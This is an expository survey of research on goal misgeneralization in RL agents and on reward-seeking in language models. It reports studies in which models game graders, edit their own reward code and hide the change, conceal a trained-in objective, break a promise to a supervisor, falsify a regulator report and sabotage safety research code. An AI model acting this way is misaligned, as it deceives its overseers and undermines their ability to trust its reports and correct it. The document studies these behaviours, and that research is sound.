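Early goals also persisted through later training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither feature. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. For example, training a red-diamond agent on red crosses strengthened its preference for red, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on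 red crosses.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts these preferences from the list of training goals. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object with features φ is:

v = φ · Sw

S is a fixed matrix that represents how readily the agents learn about each feature, and how far learning about one feature affects another. Given objects a and b, the predicted probability of reaching a first is:

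P(a) = exp(vₐ) / (1 + exp(vₐ) + exp(v_b))

The 1 stands for reaching neither. In each training stage, the method adjusts w by gradient ascent to make reaching that stage's goal more likely, with a term that keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. Each later stage starts from the values of w at the end of the previous one.

If a stage runs until nothing changes and has no unrewarded object, the goal's value ends at 1/τ, where τ is the strength of that term. The fitted τ is about 0.7, which gives a value of 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal when it is the only object. If learning about one feature doesn't affect another, the goal's features share the required increase in proportion to their learning rates. The fitted rates are about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. Starting from zero, this simplified version gives:

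| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

When the second stage begins, the red cross already has a value of 0.81 because it is red. Its value has to rise by only another 0.63, so the agent learns less about crosses. Nothing in the second stage changes the value of diamonds. If the stages are reversed, the cross ends at 0.95 and the diamond at 0.42. Psychologists have long known of a similar effect in animals, called blocking, in which a signal that already predicts food keeps the animal from learning about a new signal.

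The full method has 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents. It correctly predicts which object an agent will reach more often in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. The figure is 79.0% without attempts that reached neither object. Those percentages come from agents used in the fit, but the prediction error barely rose for agents whose histories the researchers held out. The table compares the method with simpler versions, and lower errors are better.

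| Method | Error on held-out histories | Error on two-stage agents after fitting only one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Leaving out the first stage makes the predictions much worse, while ignoring the order of the stages makes them only slightly worse. Order effects occur mainly when the two goals share a feature, and they explain only a small part of the variation. The method also does not capture everything an observer could know. Scores fitted directly to each agent's choices have an error of 0.092.

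Brown and Young used one type of network, one kind of maze and one random seed for each agent. The preference for shape probably comes from the network, since other researchers have found the same bias in image classifiers of this type. They also assumed that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit goals such as honesty.

### From the corner to the cheese

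Brown and Young compare agents after training. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, followed agents through it. Their agent is a mouse in an 11-by-11 grid. In 40% of training episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The mouse typically went through three phases:

1. It moved up or left with equal probability, whatever it saw.
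2. It headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese was on a shortest route.
3. It went straight to the cheese wherever it was.

The mouse therefore started with the substitute goal and later dropped it, although the cheese was in a random place in most of its training episodes. Stopping training in the second phase would have produced a misgeneralizing agent.

Elliott and colleagues also measured susceptibilities, which describe how each part of the network would respond if a particular starting position became slightly more common. In the first phase, the mouse behaved the same way from every position, but the susceptibilities already distinguished positions where it could reach the cheese from most others. They also distinguished a small group of positions with the cheese next to the corner, just off the mouse's likely route. The researchers suspected that these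 positions later helped the mouse learn to seek cheese, so they removed them from training. The share of runs that reached the third phase was then 67.0%, compared with 91.4% of normal runs. When they instead removed a matching set of positions near the opposite corner, it was 89.0%.

The network kept changing after its behaviour had settled. On average, the spread of the susceptibilities shrank about sevenfold during the third phase, and other measures of complexity also fell. Elliott and colleagues think the network begins this phase with separate methods for different directions and gradually merges them. Their steering tests complicate this explanation, because turning the mouse away from cheese took a stronger edit in some directions than in others, and in one group of runs this difference grew during the third phase. Whatever the explanation, agents that behave the same way can differ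 internally, and those differences could matter once the setting changes.

### Training that looks for the exceptions

If rare levels distinguish the intended goal from a substitute, training can search for them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) first shows why ordinary training may not be enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 2% of levels. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those levels, or at most 0.02 on average across all levels. If training can stop anywhere within 0.03 of the best possible average return, it could produce this policy.

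Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose judging a policy by its worst levels instead. An adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the policy's return. For the corner-seeking policy, the adversary would pick only levels with the cheese elsewhere, so the average regret could rise from 0.02 to as much as 1. They prove that any policy within 0.03 of the best score on this test is also within 0.03 of the best return on any mixture of the available levels.

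The first result shows only that misgeneralization is possible, and in the coin game, randomizing 2% of levels did help a great deal. The second result requires an adversary that can generate the revealing levels and a reward function that is correct in them. Designers may not have such a reward function, because theirs is least reliable in the cases they failed to imagine. In grid-world experiments, existing adversarial methods misgeneralized less than training on random levels, and the more advanced ones did best, though none was reliable in every case.

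Armstrong and colleagues tried a method that needs no rewards from the new levels. Their agent used unlabelled images from 50 test levels to produce two reward functions that both fit its training, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1%. A version that maximized the average of the two functions, without human input, got it in 65.4%. The result is harder to check because the algorithm is proprietary to Aligned AI, a company where some of the researchers worked.

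### A failure of data or a separate goal

A sceptic can say that none of these agents acquired a goal. In the original coin levels, getting the coin and reaching the end always happened together, so the agent could not tell which one mattered. Image classifiers make the same mistake when they identify cows by the grass around them. Langosco and colleagues accept much of this. The sceptic's best evidence is that a little extra variety in the training levels was enough to correct the coin agent.

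This explains why the agent goes to the wrong place, but the agent still goes there skilfully. Missing data could instead have left it stuck or wandering, which would be much less worrying in a more capable system. A gap in the data also doesn't predict which substitute an agent will learn. The agent trained on yellow lines followed colour, whereas most of Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape. Agents with the same final training goal also ended up with different preferences because of what they had learned earlier. The sceptic can fairly count that earlier training as data, but then the problem comes from data the agent did have, and adding more of the wrong kind could make it worse.

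The maze network is a harder case for both sides. In training, the cheese could be anywhere in a five-by-five area, so going to the corner was not enough to earn the reward. At test, the network still sometimes ignored the cheese and headed for the corner. But heading for the corner and then turning to any nearby cheese would have worked in every training maze, so the training data didn't rule out that policy. The result counts mainly against the idea that an agent must learn a single goal, right or wrong, because this network seems to have learned a mixture of goals.

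Whether the substitute counts as a goal depends on the agent. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization using Orseau's test of whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a fixed set of responses. They checked the definition on paths they had scripted through a grid, because the calculation is impractical for an agent as complex as the one in CoinRun. For that agent, "always move right" is nearly as good an explanation as any goal, especially given that it went through the wall. A fixed habit is a much poorer explanation for the agent that found its way to surplus keys in unfamiliar mazes.

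In that case at least, the goal can still differ from the reward even if the sceptic is right about the cause. The experiments are weaker evidence about whether agents come to pursue reward itself. These agents saw pictures of mazes and game levels and had no information about how training worked, so they could not easily have learned to pursue reward.

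## Whether language models come to pursue the reward itself

Unlike the agents in mazes and platform games, language models know about rewards before training begins, and many can tell when software will grade their work. Training could therefore strengthen their reasoning about the grader, as the selection argument predicts.

It is hard to tell whether a language model has come to pursue the reward itself, because a model that aims to satisfy the grader and one that aims to help the user behave the same way whenever the grader checks exactly what the user asked for. They behave differently only when the grader rewards something nobody intended and the model has learned that it does.

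### What models write about graders

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a case from a late checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. A user asked for an odd number, but a stray note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should satisfy the grader, then answered 4.

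The researchers say they picked such transcripts by hand. They also counted transcripts from tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, in which an early and a late o3 checkpoint reasoned about graders 30% to 32% of the time and acted to satisfy the grader 39% to 42% of the time. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model acted to satisfy the grader without writing about it. Turner pointed out that reasoning that does mention reward is ambiguous too.

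Telling the model in the prompt that its grader and its user disagree doesn't solve the problem, because capable models often recognize the conflict as a test. One model sided with the user, as developers would hope, but its stated reason was that it expected graders to reward that choice.

### Early tests of reward tampering

If a model tried to change its reward, that would be more direct evidence that it pursues the signal. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then put it in a new setting where it could edit the code that computed its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and tried to hide the change in seven of them. A model without this training never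 edited its reward in 100,000 trials. Turner's count of 8 in about 33,000 is lower, but both rates are far below 1%.

The experiment showed that gaming can generalize to tampering, which some people had doubted. But the rate of tampering was only about one in 700, even after training that pushed the model toward it, which is also fair evidence that the model had no strong tendency to pursue the signal. The evidence is now old and comes from a model much weaker than today's.

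### A model trained to please reward models

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built a model that exploits the biases of reward models and conceals that it does so, then asked four teams to investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt it with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

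Sheshadri and colleagues first trained the model on synthetic documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models. A language model wrote these documents in the style of ordinary web text. The biases were arbitrary, and included preferences for film recommendations, needless decimal places, reminders to vote and chocolate in recipes. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to favour answers that exploited these biases, but removed every example that involved any of five selected biases.

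The trained model also exploited the five held-out biases more often. This second stage of training had not rewarded exploiting them, so the model must have drawn on what it had learned from documents about reward models. Ordinary fine-tuning on high-scoring answers did not generalize in this way. The researchers also found a feature inside the network that was active both when the model exploited several unrelated biases and when it processed the documents describing them. This suggests a shared mechanism, although the feature also responds to chemistry terms.

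After further training to keep the objective secret, the model almost never revealed it under automated questioning, so such an aim could be hard to detect by asking. But the researchers instilled the aim deliberately. Their result shows that a language model can acquire a general tendency to do what its reward model scores highly, not whether standard training produces one.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

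Højmark and colleagues use synthetic documents to test whether models pursue the reward itself when nobody trained them to. They train a model on thousands of documents that make a claim about its grader, then observe whether its behaviour changes to match. A false claim in a prompt might look like a trick, but this training instils the claim as background fact.

The documents concern three choices of programming style that have no right answer:

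- building a list with a one-line "comprehension" or with a loop
- single or double quotation marks
- catching errors or letting the program stop

The documents attribute preferences to four authorities: the automated grader that scores code in training, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law. The law serves as a control because it should have little influence on a model. Each set contains about 4,600 documents, including style guides, news articles and transcripts of staff meetings. None describes how AI models behave, because a model could imitate the description.

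The first version of the method taught each model about only one authority, and it failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership switched to comprehensions after reading that EU law required them, because it inferred that the leadership wanted to comply. By the same logic, a model that learns its grader likes comprehensions may use them because it infers that users like them too.

The researchers therefore train two copies of the same model. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. The measure is:

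grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops) − (rate of comprehensions when users prefer them and the grader prefers loops)

A model that uses comprehensions 60% of the time, whatever it has read, has a gap of 0. A model that follows the grader nine times in ten has rates of 90% and 10%, so its gap is 80 percentage points. A model that follows users just as reliably has a gap of −80 points.

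A difference in percentages is a poor measure when a style is already nearly universal, because a rate of 98% can rise by at most two points. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore convert each rate p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting. On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% is a change of 0.70, and a rise from 50% to 60% is 0.41.

### Checking the measure on known cases

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the gap reflects whose preferences a model acts on by training three models, each to act for a different authority. They told gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to act for the grader, for users or for the leadership. For each authority, they kept the attempts in which the model did so, rewrote its reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction, and trained a fresh copy on the results.

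On short Python tasks, every model's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please. The model loyal to the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. The method worked less well with the model loyal to users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on the three other tests. The researchers note that gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before this training and that loyalty to users was the weakest of the three. They also concede that a small set of examples probably instils shallow habits, which may be easier to detect than a motive that develops during reinforcement learning.

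A more realistic check used two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by altering the test files. The table shows how often each model sided with the grader on comprehensions, averaged over the three opposing authorities.

| Model | Grader gap before learning to cheat | Grader gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
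| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and the gaps are consistent with that judgment. The documents never mentioned altering tests. This training apparently taught the models something more general about satisfying graders, since a narrow habit of editing test files would not change how a model writes lists.

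### The rise during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task. Ten of these kinds embedded the code in a moral conflict, such as whether to disable a monitor, but only the style of the code counted towards the gap.

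Averaged over all 14 tasks, the grader's lead over each of the other three authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoint. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The next table gives the estimated probability that the grader's lead grew, for the four original tasks and for the 14-task average.

| Task | Against users | Against OpenAI leadership | Against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
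| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding after a promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Programming exercises with tools | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The rise is clear on average but very uneven. The probabilities also overstate the certainty, because they account for the limited number of answers but not for chance differences between training runs, and each rate comes from a single trained copy. When the researchers repeated one condition five times on a smaller model, using sets of documents that overlapped by more than 80%, the rate varied by four to six points. One control comparison, users against EU law, also had a 0.98 probability of having grown, although the change was small.

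A more serious worry is that the late checkpoint may just make more use of what it has read. On the ten added tasks, among the answers with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned the implanted preferences rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each authority. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten tasks, so the comparison uses very little data from that checkpoint.

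The word "grader" may also be more closely associated with code than "leadership" is, and that association could strengthen as a model becomes a better programmer. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but have not yet done so.

### Promises that depend on the grader

Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, so the researchers wrote new documents in which one authority wanted the model to complete its task at all costs and the other wanted it to be honest, even if that meant admitting failure. They then tested the model on a programming task that required a restricted tool. To get access, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

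| o3 checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader wanted completion and leadership wanted honesty | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty and leadership wanted completion | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader wanted completion. It had done so about as often before reading any of the documents, so learning this did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader wanted honesty cut the rate to 9%, but learning that the leadership wanted honesty had almost no effect when the grader wanted completion. The early checkpoint became more honest in both conditions, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty or because it gave the leadership's wishes more weight.

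In a second test, the model suffered bad consequences unless it falsified a report to a regulator. The gap was again small early and large late.

These results count against the explanation that reinforcement learning gave o3 a fixed drive to finish tasks, because a model with such a drive would have broken its promise whatever the grader rewarded. Another explanation is that o3 treats the grader as its best evidence of what the developers want. This could well explain the quotation-mark results, since a model could reasonably dismiss the absurd idea that OpenAI's leaders care deeply about quotation marks, but believe that a grader checks style. It fits the promise results less well, because it is entirely believable that the leaders of an AI company want its models to keep their promises, and the late checkpoint still followed the grader.

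The gap doesn't show why a model follows its grader. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other goal, so a schemer would qualify. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had examined o3's reasoning recalls that people often called the model "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and worried less for that reason. The experiment can't confirm that description, because a model seeking influence would also do what it thought the grader rewarded.

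It is also unclear how much of this behaviour remains in the models people use. These checkpoints had no safety training, and such training might teach a model to put its developers first. One commenter on the forum version of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* expects that enough safety training could help, but notes that gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader despite having had it. Safety training that uses a grader could also teach a reward-seeker only what that grader rewards.

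### No such effect in Olmo 3

The o3 result comes from one training run of one model, and the first published attempt to repeat it on another model, Olmo 3, failed. During a course in AI safety research, vigji ran the replication and released it on December 4, 2026, with the code, documents and test outputs. Olmo 3 suits this test because its developer, the research institute Ai2, has published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. This training did not make Olmo 3 side more with its grader.

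Scale could explain the difference. Olmo 3 comes in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, according to Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3.1 7B RL-Zero Math*, and is much weaker than o3. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with the amount of reinforcement learning and with a model's awareness of its situation. The graders may matter as much as scale. Olmo 3's graders could have given it fewer chances to score well by thinking about the graders. Researchers might check this by measuring training pressure, for example with Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition.

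The two models also started reinforcement learning from different points. Olmo had already learned from example answers and then from preference comparisons. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* tracked how often the model said it was being tested. Such remarks were rare in pretraining, at about 1%, became much more common with example answers, fell sharply with preference comparisons, and rose again with reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter model roughly doubled them. If the replication is right, training can make a model more aware of tests without making it side with the grader.

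The remaining possibility is that the method missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the measure worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor setup. Models sometimes recall an implanted fact when asked about it but ignore it while coding. Testing an Olmo model trained to cheat, like Redwood's two, would help settle this. If its gap also stayed flat, the method would probably be at fault.

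For now, the replication is a good reason not to assume that reinforcement learning generally produces the rise seen in o3, but it casts little doubt on the o3 result itself, which had its own controls.

### What reward hacking generalizes to

Language models have gamed specifications far more often than they have tampered with rewards. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Such cheating can come from narrow habits, which leaves open what else a model learns along with it.

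A language model trained on some ways of cheating at least learns new ones. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberately flawed checker. After fine-tuning on some exploits, models of the gpt-oss family were much more likely to use exploits they had not been trained on, whether or not anyone asked them to cheat.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a broader effect in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's pipeline in which cheating was possible. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users and, in 12% of trials, tried to sabotage code for AI safety research, though neither behavior had been rewarded. Ordinary safety training made it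 behave well in chat but not in all agentic tasks.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports partial success in repeating this with open models, including a 7-billion-parameter Olmo. So Olmo models can evidently acquire bad motives or habits from reinforcement learning that rewards cheating. The researchers also found more misalignment when they did not penalize the model for departing from its original behaviour and the model reasoned openly about the hack.

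A model that cared only about its score would have had no reason to do any of this. The Anthropic model's attempt to sabotage a safety project, for example, earned it nothing. More likely, the model learned to act like the sort of character who cheats. An experiment with inoculation prompting supports this explanation. MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which changed what cheating meant but not how it was rewarded. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

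Reward hacking can therefore generalize in at least two directions. Redwood's models became more responsive to their beliefs about graders, and Anthropic's became more malicious. Both could well occur together, and measuring one reveals little about the other.

### Grader awareness inside the network

A model may also represent its grader without mentioning it. In 2026 Anthropic began reporting on this in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

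Claude Fable 5's rates of awareness of being graded are higher where that awareness would be most useful. Digital Applied (2026), a firm that reviewed the system card, reports awareness in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of grader exploitation, and actively exploitative awareness in 6%. Anthropic detected most of this by translating the model's internal activity into text, which can produce false alarms, and used linear probes as a check. A comment on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* quotes Anthropic as writing that the awareness mostly seemed to be a passive belief that the model would be graded. In some cases the model did seem to act on purpose to satisfy the grader.

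Awareness of being graded doesn't by itself make a model reward-seeking, just as a student who knows an essay will be marked may still write what they think is true. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by Højmark and colleagues, acknowledges that these findings are consistent with the trend in o3 but don't measure reward-seeking directly.

Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representations of grader awareness while it worked. The model's reward fell, and so did the rates of three behaviours that the graders probably encouraged. But the changes were "primarily superficial", mostly in habits of style and presentation that were not obviously desirable. There was no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour, which one might expect to see if the model had been behaving well only to satisfy the grader.

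The representations were also less active in deployment than in training. When Anthropic made its training environments look more like deployment, some of the same coding habits changed significantly, but grader awareness fell modestly at most, so something else must also drive those habits. Grader awareness does affect what Fable 5 does, but on this evidence it appears to matter much less than beliefs about the grader did for o3 in the promise-breaking test. The two tests differ in almost every respect, including the developer, the safety training and the behaviour measured, so the contrast can't safely be attributed to any one difference.

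### Where Turner's predictions stand

The promise-breaking result is not a counterexample to Turner's prediction that standard training will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, even though 87% is above his threshold of 70%. In the promise test, the grader rewarded completing the task, so the model never had to choose between the task and the reward. It gave up honesty rather than the task, and it made no attempt to alter the reward or the process that assigned it. Answering 4 to a request for an odd number comes closer to a counterexample, because the model abandoned the task for a score, but the evidence is a single selected transcript.

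Only the tampering experiment tested directly for interference with the reward signal, and its result supports Turner's prediction. The cheating that METR and EleutherAI describe is specification gaming, which is consistent with his prediction.

The late o3 checkpoint was still reward-seeking in the weaker sense that his conditions leave out. It became more reward-seeking during a real training run, although nobody had asked for that.
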